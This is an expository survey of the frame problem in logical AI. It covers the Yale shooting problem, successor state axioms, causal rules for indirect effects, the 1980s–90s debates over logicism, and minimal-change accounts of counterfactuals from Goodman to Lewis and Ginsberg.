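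Baker and Ginsberg found a weakness in the treatment of indirect effects. It appears when we add a fluent "dead" and the constraint that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. We would like to infer that shooting causes "dead" to become true. But another way to minimize causes is to let loading the gun kill Fred. He is then already dead when the shot comes, so shooting does not have to cause "dead". Each version includes causes that the other lacks, so neither is smaller. One could list the effect of shooting on "dead" by hand, but in a larger domain nobody could list every such consequence. Baker and Ginsberg considered none of the suggested remedies completely satisfactory.

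They also report Hanks and McDermott's objection that these descriptions of causality were far from intuitive, although non-monotonic logics were supposed to allow intuitive descriptions. The objection is partly a matter of taste, but "loading a gun makes it loaded" is easier to understand than an ordering of models by the time of their abnormalities.

### Successor state axioms

Reiter's 1991 solution works without minimization, building on the idea of writing axioms that state which actions could explain a change. Schubert's *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* credits this idea to Andrew Haas (1987). For example, if a robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterwards, the action must have been putting the object down. It follows that any other action leaves the object in the robot's hand, so no separate axiom is needed for each one. Edwin Pednault had also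 shown how to generate frame axioms automatically from effect axioms.

Reiter combined these ideas in one axiom for each fluent, called a successor state axiom. Leaving aside the conditions under which an action is possible, it has the form

T(F, RESULT(a, s)) ↔ [a makes F true in s] ∨ [T(F, s) ∧ ¬(a makes F false in s)]

The bracketed phrases stand for formulas that list the relevant actions and circumstances. Fluent F is true after action a exactly when either a makes F true, or F was already true and a does not make it false.

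For the shooting story, suppose that loading is the only way to load the gun, and that firing is the only way to empty it. The axiom for "loaded" is

T(LOADED, RESULT(a, s)) ↔ a = LOAD ∨ [T(LOADED, s) ∧ a ≠ SHOOT]

Nothing brings Fred back to life, and only a shot from a loaded gun kills him, so the axiom for "alive" is

T(ALIVE, RESULT(a, s)) ↔ T(ALIVE, s) ∧ ¬[a = SHOOT ∧ T(LOADED, s)]

We also need the facts that Fred is alive in S0 and that LOAD, WAIT and SHOOT are three different actions. Fred's death follows in classical logic:

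1. S1 results from LOAD. By the axiom for "loaded", the gun is loaded in S1. LOAD is not SHOOT, so by the axiom for "alive", Fred is still alive.
2. S2 results from WAIT. The gun was loaded in S1 and WAIT is not SHOOT, so the gun is loaded in S2. For the same reason Fred is alive in S2.
3. S3 results from SHOOT, and the gun was loaded in S2. By the axiom for "alive", Fred is not alive in S3.

Reiter's axioms have no anomalous model, because the axiom for "loaded" implies that a wait cannot empty a gun. A contributor to a colloquium of ETAI, an online journal of AI research, faulted simple minimization for violating the principle that later actions should not change beliefs about the past. Under minimization, an agent believes that the gun is loaded after the wait, but loses that belief once it considers the shot. Under Reiter's axioms, the proof that the gun is loaded in S2 does not use the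 shot, so considering the shot cannot invalidate the proof.

This approach also handles evidence from the end of a story. In the murder mystery, Fred is dead after the wait. Waiting does not kill anyone, so he was dead before it, and only a shot from a loaded gun could have killed him. For the stolen car, an axiom would list the actions that move a car, such as driving, towing and theft. If we know that the car was there in the morning and is gone now, we can infer that one of these happened in between but not when, which is the right result.

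The household robot needs only one such axiom for each fluent, with the effects built in.

All this assumes that the author has listed every cause of change in each fluent. Brachman and Levesque (2005) assume the same when they ask what would count as a solution, since they start from someone who has already written down all the effect axioms. Circumscription was supposed to let us infer that there were no other causes of change. In Reiter's solution the author asserts it, by writing "exactly when" where the effect axioms had only "if". Suppose we later learn that an accomplice can unload the gun. We can't just add this fact, because it contradicts the axiom for "loaded". Somebody has to revise the list of effects and generate a new axiom. The reasoning inside the theory is monotonic, and the step that new information can overturn now happens outside it, when the author decides that the list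 is complete.

A report that Fred survived the shot causes a worse problem here than it did under circumscription, because it contradicts the axioms, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The reasoner gets no indication that the gun may have come unloaded. Reiter also had to assume that no action makes a fluent both true and false in the same circumstances.

### The suitcase with two latches

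Successor state axioms require a list of every effect, including the indirect ones, which is hard to write for a complex domain. In a large computer program, changing the data that one variable points to also changes the data reached through every other variable that points to the same place, and listing these effects case by case would be impractical. It is easier to write a general constraint and derive the indirect effects from it. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that constraints that refer only to the truth values of fluents are too weak to derive these effects.

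Lin's example is a suitcase with a spring-loaded lid and two latches. Whenever both latches are up, the lid is open. Suppose the first latch is down, the second is up and the lid is closed, and someone raises the first latch. The other two fluents, the position of the second latch and whether the lid is open, have four combinations of values.

| Second latch | Lid | Further changes | Satisfies the constraint | Minimal |
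|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | open | lid opens | yes | yes |
| down | closed | second latch drops | yes | yes |
| down | open | both | yes | no |
| up | closed | none | no | no |

The constraint rules out the last row, and the third involves more changes than necessary. In the first row, the lid springs open, as it should. In the second, the lid stays shut and the other latch drops by itself. Each of these two outcomes takes only one further change, so a rule of minimal change does not favor either. Preferring late changes would not help, because both changes happen at the same moment. Nor would attaching abnormality to states, as Baker and Ginsberg did, because each outcome still has an abnormality that the other lacks.

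The trouble is that the constraint does not represent the direction of causation. "If both latches are up, the lid is open" is logically equivalent to "if the first latch is up and the lid is closed, the second latch is down". But raised latches cause the lid to be open, while a closed lid does not pull a latch down. Lin therefore introduced a predicate, Caused, to represent that something causes a fluent to have a certain value. The constraint can then be written as a rule that when both latches are up, something causes the lid to be open, which implies nothing about what causes a latch to be down.

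McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, gave an exact test for such directed rules. Let S be the old state, E the direct effect of the action, and C the set of causal rules. A state S′ is a possible result if

S′ = { L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢C L }

Here L is a statement that some fluent is true or that it is false, and S ∩ S′ is the set of facts that hold both before and after. The formula means that the new state must contain exactly the statements that follow from these unchanged facts, the direct effect and the causal rules. As with Reiter's test for extensions, we have to guess the new state and then check it.

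For the suitcase, the only causal rule is

Up(L1) ∧ Up(L2) ⇒ Open

If we guess that the lid opens, the unchanged fact is that the second latch is up, and the direct effect is that the first is up. The rule then gives an open lid, so we have derived the whole guess and it passes. If we guess that the second latch drops, the unchanged fact is that the lid is closed, and the direct effect is the same. We cannot apply the rule in reverse to derive the lowered latch, so that change is unexplained and the guess fails. With the ordinary constraint in place of the rule, we could have derived the lowered latch, and both guesses would have passed.

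McCain and Turner used a similar example, with two switches and a light that is on when the switches are in the same position. Lifschitz had handled that case in 1990 by dividing the fluents into those that persist by default and those that do not. Directed rules make that classification unnecessary because a rule that runs from the switches to the light can't be used to conclude that a change in the light moved a switch.

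Directed rules can also make an action impossible. Suppose Fred is dead and anyone who walks must be alive. If we treat this constraint as an ordinary implication, an action that makes Fred walk also brings him back to life. If we instead use the rule that being dead causes not walking, no state passes the test, so nobody can make Fred walk. Whoever writes the constraints still has to choose the right form for each one. McCain and Turner imagine an emperor who permits at most one of two blocks to be yellow. If the second block is already yellow, one way of writing the decree implies that painting the first block yellow changes the colour of the second, while another implies that nobody can paint the first block yellow.

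McCain's dissertation applied the same idea to whole histories. Every fact in a history needs a cause, but the initial facts and the agent's actions need no further explanation, and a fluent that keeps its value counts as caused to do so. In the shooting story, nothing causes the gun to become unloaded during the wait, so the theory rules out the anomalous history. The theory also handles simultaneous actions. For example, a difference in height between the sides of a bowl causes its soup to spill, so the soup stays in when two hands lift both sides together.

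McCain was careful to say that his rules give the conditions under which something causes a fact, without identifying the cause. The rules therefore determine which histories are possible, which is enough for prediction and planning but not for explanation. Suppose one switch controls two lights, A and B. Whenever A is on, something causes B to be on, so a program might answer "Why is B on?" with "Because A is on." That explanation is wrong even though the rule is true, because the switch controls both lights. A person who acted on it would try to turn B off by unscrewing the bulb in A.

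Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, describes a program that turns direct effects and causal rules into Reiter's successor state axioms. Take the action of raising the first latch of the suitcase. By the general formula, the lid is open afterwards if both latches are then up or if it was open before. The first latch is up afterwards, and the second stays as it was. Substituting these facts gives an axiom that refers only to the situation before the action: the lid is open afterwards exactly when the second latch was already up or the lid was already open. The user writes one rule about the lid, and the program works out the indirect effects of every action. If the rules are circular, the result can be indeterminate. For example, a rule that p causes p does not determine whether an action makes p true when it was false before.

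### Proving where a method works

Each of these methods handled the examples its inventor had considered, but several failed on the next example someone tried. In the early 1990s Erik Sandewall, a computer scientist at Linköping University in Sweden, proposed evaluating such methods with proofs about whole classes of scenarios instead of individual examples.

Sandewall first defined the right answers without using any default logic. The definition works like a simulation. The world starts in some state, an agent acts, the action changes certain fluents according to a fixed specification, and the other fluents keep their values. The intended histories are all the permitted runs that agree with the observations. A non-monotonic logic is correct for a class of scenarios if its preferred models match the intended histories for every scenario in the class.

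This standard explains the mixed record of the preference for late changes. The method does well when the starting state is known, the actions have definite results and there are no later observations. The stolen car and the murder mystery both include a later observation. Actions with uncertain results cause a different failure. If a coin lies heads up and someone tosses it, the intended histories include one in which it lands tails, but a rule that avoids change keeps only those in which it lands heads.

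A logic called PMON handles the coin by marking the fluents an action may affect and the times when it may affect them. Fluents change only where marked, and the logic minimizes the marks. Gustafsson and Doherty's *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* reports that PMON is correct at least for a class called K-IA. In Sandewall's notation, K stands for accurate and complete knowledge of the actions, I for inertia (persistence), and A for actions with alternative results. Indirect effects fall outside this class, so Gustafsson and Doherty added causal rules to handle them.

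In a related plan, Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz defined a small language, called A, for stating the direct effects of actions, with its meaning fixed in advance. McCain reports that G. Neelakantan Kartha proved in 1993 that translations from A into the methods of Pednault, Reiter and Baker are sound and complete, meaning that each method yields all the correct conclusions and no others. The three methods therefore agree wherever effects are direct and definite, even though they look very different.

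These theorems are much better evidence than a list of solved puzzles, but they hold only within the class. The K in K-IA is another form of Reiter's completeness assumption, and no theorem about the class can establish that a particular kitchen or hospital belongs to it.

### What "more or less solved" covers

Murray Shanahan's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the frame problem, "in its technical guise", to be "more-or-less solved". He means that several methods now derive the right conclusions without frame axioms, even when actions happen together, have uncertain or indirect effects, or change things continuously. He considers these methods adequate for research in logic-based AI. Lifschitz judges Reiter's default for persistence similarly, describing it as the basis for important applications. Both verdicts seem right for the problem as McCarthy and Hayes stated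 it in 1969. Leora Morgenstern, an IBM researcher who had worked on the Yale shooting problem, argued in 1996, however, that the frame problem remained unsolved and that virtually all research on it was fundamentally flawed.

Even on the favourable verdict, computation remains one difficulty. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) accepts that successor state axioms solve the problem of representing what stays the same, but treats inferring it as a separate problem. A program that applies the axioms directly has to work through every fluent after each action, though only a few have changed. Thielscher instead wrote axioms that update the state as a whole.

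Persistence is a good default only if most fluents survive most actions, which also depends on the choice of fluents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with the "fridgeon", defined as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. No programmer would choose such a predicate, but none of the logics provides a reason to exclude it.

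The largest gap is the qualification problem. Reiter's axiom for "alive" implies that every shot from a loaded gun kills Fred. If the axiom also requires the powder to be dry, a reasoner that knows nothing about the powder can no longer prove that Fred dies, so the formalization also needs a default that powder is normally dry. Baker and Ginsberg's blocks world shows how to supply such defaults, and McCain and Turner's rules derive some conditions from the constraints. Both methods work only with what somebody has written down. If the firing pin is missing and no axiom mentions firing pins, there is nothing to minimize and no rule to violate. The reasoner validly proves that Fred will die, and nothing in the proof indicates that a condition is missing.

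## What the researchers concluded about their own field

Between 1986 and 1998, McCarthy, McDermott, Hayes and others who had built these logics also judged the whole attempt to formalize common sense in logic. Their statements are a different kind of evidence from a counterexample or a theorem. They show what the researchers tried, what they counted as success and where they got stuck, and they deserve most weight where researchers concede a weakness in their own work. They cannot prove that a method will never work, because someone else may solve a problem that one researcher gave up on.

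### McDermott's change of mind

McDermott's "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) attacked logicism, a view he had held himself. Reichgelt (1987), in a review that summarized the paper, listed him among logicism's adherents, together with McCarthy and Hayes. *Computational Intelligence* published replies from other researchers. In one of these, *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) wrote that McDermott reminded him of ex-Communists who are fiercer than born conservatives, but he thought McDermott too reasonable to be quite that type.

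McDermott presented logicism as an argument. An intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge, which it must represent somehow. Researchers can and should write this knowledge down before they write the program. Their notation needs a precise account of meaning, and the only candidate is the one logicians use, which defines a sentence's meaning by the models that make it true. The program then draws new conclusions from its knowledge, largely by deduction.

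McDermott gave up logicism because he stopped believing that much of reasoning is deduction. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a note among McCarthy's files, preserves his remark, "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions." Someone who finds an empty soda cup can work out what probably happened but can't deduce it, since other causes could have left the same cup. If a program mostly reasons in ways other than deduction, knowing what follows logically from its sentences doesn't tell researchers what it will conclude, so they can't check the knowledge they have written down until the program exists.

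McDermott also criticized six defences of logicism. One was to keep the facts in logic and add a "meta-theory" about how to use them. He replied that if such a theory could be as powerful as one liked, "then we might as well admit that we are programming after all". Another defence was that non-monotonic logics extend deduction to plausible inference. McDermott objected that these logics are uncomputable. For a sufficiently expressive language, no procedure can always determine whether a default's conclusion is consistent with everything else. The shooting problem had also shown that even when somebody could work out the conclusions, they might be wrong.

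### McCarthy's case for carrying on

McCarthy replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* in October 1986, before the critique appeared in print. He called logic "the only game in town" and bet that anyone who devised another language for general common sense would end up reintroducing most of it. He reported that his group alone had already produced two formalisms that solved the "Fred's death" problem by giving earlier events priority. He said McDermott might be lucky and find a problem that took years, but this one had been solved "in a few months in a quite general way".

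He was right that the shooting story could be solved, but "quite general" was too strong a claim, because giving priority to earlier events is the same preference that fails on the stolen car. His concessions are more informative. He granted that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it, and that even toy worlds posed serious unsolved problems. He also gave deduction a limited role, arguing that reasoning within a model of a situation is very like proving that a plan will work. Deciding that the model fits the world well enough, the step that fails in the missing firing pin example, takes other kinds of reasoning as well, he argued.

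*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* gives the best answer to McDermott's remark about deduction. On this account, the question is which inferences deduction can usefully carry out. People who have never studied geometry can see by visual intuition that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and deductive geometry later turned that step into a proof. Similarly, nobody could deduce that a program written in ALGOL tests for prime numbers until ALGOL had a formal semantics. Such advances took many years of foundational work, and formalizing common sense would too. This is a good reason for patience, but slow progress can't test an argument that predicts long periods of it, so the argument gives no indication of when to stop.

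### Whether knowledge can be written down before its use

Doyle (1987), McDermott's old collaborator, thought McDermott had given up too much. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, he agreed with most of the critique but thought the logicists had made a different mistake, which was to treat reasoning as part of an agent's structure when it is something the agent does. Most of what follows from a set of beliefs is useless, and the beliefs alone don't determine which conclusions are worth drawing. Two agents with the same beliefs could be "intelligent or stupid, competent or comatose", depending on their motivations. Doyle therefore treated a default as a preference for making a particular assumption. An agent can compute with such preferences even where the original logics are uncomputable. He still wanted to specify a program before writing it, provided that the specification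 covered preferences and plans as well as facts.

On this view, a selection criterion that comes from outside the facts is acceptable, although Hanks and McDermott had counted it against the logics. But researchers still have to explain why an agent should prefer to assume that the gun stays loaded rather than that Fred stays alive.

Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik of Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California, thought McDermott hadn't gone far enough. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), they rejected the idea of writing the knowledge down first. People who built expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's know-how, found that much of what they needed was in no textbook. They discovered what was missing by letting the specialist work with the program and comparing the two. Bobrow and Stefik also argued that facts about topology, geometry and materials wouldn't combine unaided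 just because they were written in a single language, for instance to determine whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. "It takes knowledge to add knowledge," they wrote. They wanted to use logic to lay out the assumptions and steps behind a conclusion so that people could check them, not to find the conclusion.

This testimony comes from people with working systems, but each expert system served a narrow purpose. The logicists wanted knowledge that a machine could also use for purposes its designer hadn't foreseen. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, agreed that this requirement was important and that explicit statements meet it better than anything else known. He also credited the logicists with drawing attention to the content of knowledge, but he denied that anyone could specify that content without regard to its use.

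His evidence came from QA3, an early program by Cordell Green that combined the situation calculus with automatic theorem proving. On harder tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or writing a sorting program, QA3's success depended critically on how Green formulated the axioms. Two sets of axioms can have the same models and still differ in whether a program can use them.

Inconsistency was a further difficulty. Hewitt's *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) considers whether the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant will be safe on a given day. One small theory of the plant implies that it will be, and another implies that it won't. Deduction works well inside each theory but can't decide between them. If each theory supplied a default, the result would resemble the Nixon diamond.

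As Birnbaum understood him, McCarthy had proposed at a workshop to reconcile rival theories about a nuclear plant by adding "unless something is abnormal" to every belief, joining the theories and circumscribing abnormality. Birnbaum objected that the result would be consistent, but nobody would know what it implied. The shooting problem had shown how hard it was to determine the minimal models of just three or four beliefs, and this knowledge base would be large. Sandewall's theorems later answered part of this objection, but the class K-IA requires accurate and complete knowledge of the actions, which the rival theories do not provide.

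### What it means to say nothing about waiting

Researchers still working on the problem raised similar doubts a decade later. Morgenstern chaired a panel on how to evaluate theories of action and change, and ETAI's *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation* continued it online from October 1997 to January 1998. Inviting others to argue, she complained that researchers kept producing theories but rarely analysed them, and referred to "the miserable state of research in nonmonotonic reasoning and action today". Hector Geffner, another participant, thought that the most basic problems had largely been solved and that default languages were in many cases ready for outsiders to use.

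The computer scientist David Poole drew a distinction that explains some of this disagreement. Some researchers want a modelling language. Its users already have a domain in mind and follow a manual to express it, and what they leave out may also carry meaning. Poole's examples were Prolog and Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. Other researchers want a system that draws whatever sensible conclusions it can from a store of commonsense facts, without anyone prescribing how those facts are written down.

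The axioms of the shooting story contain nothing about waiting. In a modelling language, that omission can mean that waiting has no effects, as it does in Reiter's successor state axioms. In a store of facts, it means only that nobody has provided any information about waiting. Shanahan and Hayes (1998), in *Research methodology*, argued about the story without settling which meaning they intended.

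Hayes said that he had never considered the Yale shooting problem a problem. Shanahan replied that any solution to the frame problem had to handle the story, and that several early ones couldn't. Hayes answered with an example. If we saw someone load a gun and take it behind a curtain, and later the trigger was pulled and nothing happened, we would conclude that the gun had been unloaded behind the curtain. He argued that the axioms describe an unspecified event like this one, and that only the word "wait" makes the conclusion look foolish. People know that a gun stays loaded during a wait because they know that bullets are solid and don't evaporate or pass through metal. A gun that fires only while its wick is wet with acetone satisfies the same axioms, but it does unload itself if the shooter waits too long.

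Hayes's curtain example includes the failed shot, which is evidence that the original story lacks. Without that evidence, his argument supports suspending judgement about the gun, as circumscription does. Circumscription was therefore correct as a way of reasoning from a store of facts, but it failed as a modelling language because whoever wrote the axioms meant that waiting changes nothing, and circumscription did not yield that conclusion.

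### Whether the notation created the frame problem

Hayes and McCarthy named the frame problem, which gives weight to Hayes's later opinion that it was an artifact of the situation calculus. He argued that the notation suits a world of snapshots in which only the robot moves. A plant's growth, for example, has to be written as an action called "grow", as if someone could perform it. The axioms also run from past to future, although people reason just as readily from a death back to the shot that caused it. Researchers in natural language, qualitative physics and industrial planning did not regard the frame problem as a central difficulty, and Hayes thought this was because they used other notations.

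There is good evidence against the stronger form of this claim. Hanks and McDermott had found the same two outcomes after replacing the situation calculus with a logic of time. Sandewall replied in the ETAI debate that formalisms with explicit numerical time could already handle outside events, continuous change and reasoning about the past. Planning programs also assume persistence. STRIPS, an early planner that Birnbaum discusses, kept lists of the facts that each action adds and deletes, and left the rest of its database unchanged. This builds persistence into the procedure, which works as long as an action's results don't depend on the circumstances.

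The notation accounts for some of the technical trouble, including the long table of frame axioms, but an agent using any notation has to decide what its action leaves unchanged. Hayes himself observed in January 1998 that the frame problem seems a problem only because we feel we should be able to exploit the fact that most events have limited consequences. A planner has the same reason to exploit that fact.

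### Intuition and small examples as tests

Hayes also complained that the field had nothing to test its theories against except a vague sense of what is reasonable. Linguists have data on which sentences native speakers accept, but nobody had comparable data on common sense. An example also can't test a logic by itself, because if the conclusion looks wrong, a better choice of axioms might have fixed it.

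Shanahan's answer was to build robots that use a logical theory to choose their actions. The "acid test" is then whether the robot does what it is supposed to do. Hayes admired the work but pointed out that the robot's sensors and design also affect its performance, so its success or failure is weak evidence about the logic. Sandewall preferred to define the intended conclusions mathematically and leave psychologists to find out whether people would draw them. Hayes thought the psychology had to come first, since otherwise the results were pure mathematics. Sandewall replied that control engineers use the concept of a state every day without consulting anyone's intuitions. That is a fair defence of work like his group's modelling of an unmanned aircraft, but it doesn't justify a claim to have captured common sense.

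Researchers tested their logics on small stories. For example, Schubert (1994) used a collection of about a dozen problems, including the "Yale turkey shoot", in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*. Sandewall described the usual procedure as accepting a logic until somebody finds a counterexample, then looking for another that gets at least that example right. Hayes described a longer cycle in which researchers invent a formalism for a real problem, the formalism falls short, its failings become a research topic, and the research eventually loses touch with the original problem.

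The published record supports both descriptions, as the stolen car and the other counterexamples to the repairs illustrate. Researchers also knew the right answer to each story before they began, so a method's success on all of them was little evidence that it would handle the next one.

Large formalizations might have been a better test, but there were few. Hayes called it "virtually impossible to actually publish a knowledge representation itself", and said that formalizations usually appeared as counterexamples to somebody's technique. Shanahan had managed to publish axioms relating a mobile robot's actions and sensors to the world around it, and had won a conference's best-paper prize for them in 1996. He still agreed with the complaint and called for more such papers.

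### Relevance and the choice of predicates

Philosophers saw a wider problem, which they called epistemological because it concerns what an agent can know. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces it with three robots. The first needs to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without realizing that the bomb will come too. The second robot is built to deduce the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is working out how many times the wheels will turn. The third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. Its bomb goes off while it sits outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences it has judged irrelevant.

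Part of the difficulty is computational, and programs can handle that part with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the facts that an action changes and leaves the rest of its database unexamined. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this leaves open how a robot could know that it has found everything that changed. The robot can't consider only what is relevant, because relevance depends on the task. Taking a cup out of a cupboard matters to a robot making tea because it can now fill the cup, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard because it can now reach the shelf underneath.

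Fodor held that anything an agent knows could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action, and called the result "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". One reply is that people don't solve this problem either. Novice chess players miss consequences they have all the information to derive, so a robot could also stop early and sometimes be wrong. Fodor answered that a designer can't learn from human fallibility when the robot should stop. Fast retrieval isn't enough to solve the problem, because a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins only after somebody has chosen those words.

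Fodor's argument is strong against a designer who hopes to list in advance what is relevant to what. It does not rule out a machine that judges relevance well enough, since people somehow do. Dennett made a related point when he called the frame problem everyone's problem and credited AI with discovering it.

Fodor's fridgeons, defined as any particles that exist while his fridge is switched on, raise a separate question about persistence. A logic can state concisely what switching off the fridge does to them, so the difficulty is in justifying the choice of predicates rather than in the notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that time has been both green and grue, so the same observations also seem to support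 the prediction that later emeralds will be blue.

A similar predicate reverses the answer to the shooting problem. A gun is "switch-loaded" at a given moment if it is loaded and the wait has not ended, or if it is unloaded and the wait has ended. Loading the gun makes it switch-loaded. Suppose this fluent replaces LOADED and is assumed to persist in the same way. In the story where the gun comes unloaded during the wait, it stays switch-loaded and Fred stays alive, so there are no abnormalities. In the intended story, there are two abnormalities, because the gun stops being switch-loaded and then Fred dies. Circumscription therefore has a single minimal model, in which Fred survives. The logic treats both fluents alike, so the reason for using "loaded" has to come from what we know about guns.

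## Minimal change and causal models as accounts of counterfactuals

In a 1947 paper on counterfactuals, Nelson Goodman had already met the problem of what stays the same. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different, given what did happen. One of Goodman's examples is "If that match had been scratched, it would have lighted", said of a match that nobody struck. The claim seems true, but scratching alone doesn't imply a flame. The match also has to be dry and well made, with enough oxygen around it. To evaluate the counterfactual, we add such facts to the supposition that someone scratched the match, and ask whether a flame follows by the laws of nature. Goodman asked which facts we may add.

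We can't add all the facts, because one of them is that nobody scratched the match. We also can't add just any fact that is consistent with the supposition. For example, the match did not light. If we hold that fixed, together with the oxygen and the good workmanship, it follows that the match was not dry. We would then have to say that if someone had scratched the match, it would have been wet. The anomalous model of the shooting story arises in the same way, when we assume that Fred stays alive and infer that the gun is unloaded.

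Goodman considered admitting only facts that would still have been true if someone had scratched the match. But that condition is itself a counterfactual, so the definition is circular. Chateaubriand, who later examined the paper in detail, considers this problem of relevant conditions the central issue for Goodman's approach.

### The closest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) replaced the list of facts with a comparison between possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. As *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?* summarizes their rule, "if A were true, C would be true" holds exactly when C is true in the closest worlds in which A is true, meaning those most similar to the actual world. Lewis's more careful version requires some world with both A and C to be closer than any world with A but not C. This version works even when there is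 no closest world, only an endless series of closer ones. Kautz's car theft example produces such a series, because the unknown thief could always have come a little later.

Counterfactuals are non-monotonic in their suppositions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes Lewis's example of a party that would have been lively if Otto had come, dreary if Otto and Anna had both come, and lively again if Waldo had come as well. If "would have" expressed a strict implication, adding guests to the supposition could never make a true claim false. Under the closest-worlds rule it can, because the closest world in which Otto comes may be one in which Anna stays at home.

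The rule has the same structure as circumscription in that both use an ordering as the selection criterion, but the rule compares worlds by their similarity to ours instead of comparing abnormalities. Lewis left this similarity ordering vague in 1973.

### Nixon and the nuclear button

Kit Fine objected to the rule in a 1975 review of Lewis's book. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button that launches the nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses the button and the signal never reaches the launcher is much more like the actual world than one in which most of humanity dies. If closeness is ordinary similarity, the rule implies that there would have been no nuclear war.

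| | Shooting story | Nixon story |
|---|---|---|
| Event under consideration | someone fires the gun | Nixon presses the button |
| State of the mechanism | the gun is loaded | the line to the launcher works |
| Intended result | Fred dies | war |
| What the anomalous outcome preserves | Fred's life | peace |
| What it changes instead | the gun comes unloaded | the signal fails |

In each case, a small unexplained failure in the mechanism prevents a large change in the result. The story's writer takes for granted that the mechanism works, but the formal rule gives this assumption no priority over the assumption that people stay alive.

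The rule fails worse in Nixon's case than in Fred's. Circumscription does not settle whether Fred dies. Ordinary similarity gives a definite but wrong answer about Nixon, so an agent that followed it would consider pressing the button safe.

### Lewis's ranked criteria

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that the similarity in question is not the kind people judge offhand. He ranked four considerations:

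1. avoid big, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature;
2. maximize the region of space and time in which the world matches ours perfectly;
3. avoid even small, local violations of law;
4. give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

Lewis assumed for the sake of argument that the laws are deterministic. If Nixon presses the button in a world with the same past as ours, then our laws must be violated somewhere in that world, perhaps in a few of Nixon's neurons. Lewis called such a violation a miracle, and compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

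| World | Miracles | Perfect match with actual history |
|---|---|---|
| Same past, then war | one small | the whole past |
| Different past throughout | none | none |
| Same past, then the signal fails | two small | the whole past |
| Same past, then the signal fails and every trace of the press vanishes | one small, one big | the past and the future |

The first world is the closest. The second loses by the second criterion and the fourth by the first. The third, Fine's world, seems to have a peaceful future like ours, but it never matches ours perfectly again because pressing the button leaves fingerprints, a memory and a faint warmth in the wires. Approximate similarity counts for almost nothing, so the second small miracle adds almost no similarity that counts, and the third criterion rules this world out.

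A simpler remedy is to count any world without miracles as closer than any world with one. In *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Jonathan Bennett notes that the failed signal would then no longer be a problem. Under deterministic laws, however, this rule would select the second row of the table, in which Nixon's decision follows from a different history reaching back indefinitely.

Lewis's criteria give the right answer, but he chose them so that the first world would come out closest. Hanks and McDermott had objected to circumscription on the same ground. Lewis has a better defence than most of the logicians, because his criteria never mention before and after. *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss, 2003) describes how he nevertheless used them, with contingent facts about our universe, to argue that the future depends counterfactually on the present while the past usually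 does not. A world can diverge from our history through one small miracle, but it needs a big one to rejoin it. So the criteria explain more than the case they were chosen to fit, though Lewis was also looking for this result.

Lewis's similarity criteria fail to settle an example with a coin. Lucky bets on tails, a truly random coin lands heads, and Lucky loses. Most people would agree that if Lucky had bet on heads, Lucky would have won. But there is a world where Lucky bets on heads and wins because the coin still lands heads, and another where Lucky bets on heads and still loses because the coin lands tails. Neither world needs a miracle after the bet, and the remaining similarities to the actual world are the approximate kind that Lewis discounted. The fact that placing a bet does not affect a coin seems to settle the matter, but the criteria include nothing about what affects what.

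### Minimal change in AI programs

In *Counterfactuals*, Ginsberg (1986) brought the closest-worlds rule into AI by applying it to a set of sentences S in a database. To evaluate "if p, then q", a program finds the subsets of S that are consistent with p and give up as little of S as possible, excluding any that the user has marked as unacceptable. The counterfactual holds if q follows from p together with each of the remaining subsets.

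Suppose the database contains four sentences about Goodman's match: it is dry, nobody scratched it, it did not light, and dry matches light when scratched. To add that someone scratched it, we have to give up "nobody scratched it" and one other sentence. We can protect the law about matches by marking any set without it as unacceptable. We can then restore consistency by giving up either "dry" or "did not light", so we can't conclude that the match would have lit. An order of preference among the sets would decide between the two, but somebody has to provide it. Ginsberg presented this as a strength. The account was formally identical to Lewis's, and it let the user encode the context on which a counterfactual depends.

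Thomason was less favourable in *Conditionals and Action Logics*, finding many good ideas in this work but judging that it failed to separate causal conditionals from conditionals about what to believe. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is a sensible response to surprising news, whereas "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is a claim about a conspiracy. Thomason also argued that trying to specify the right notion of similarity raises Goodman's problems again.

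The distinction became important when Ginsberg and David Smith used the method to predict the results of actions. Their *Reasoning about action. I* (1988) offered the method as a solution to the frame problem in domains too rich for anyone to list every consequence. Winslett's *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988) showed that it did not solve the frame, ramification or qualification problem, even under simplifying restrictions. She attributed the failure to confusing the state of the world with a description of that state.

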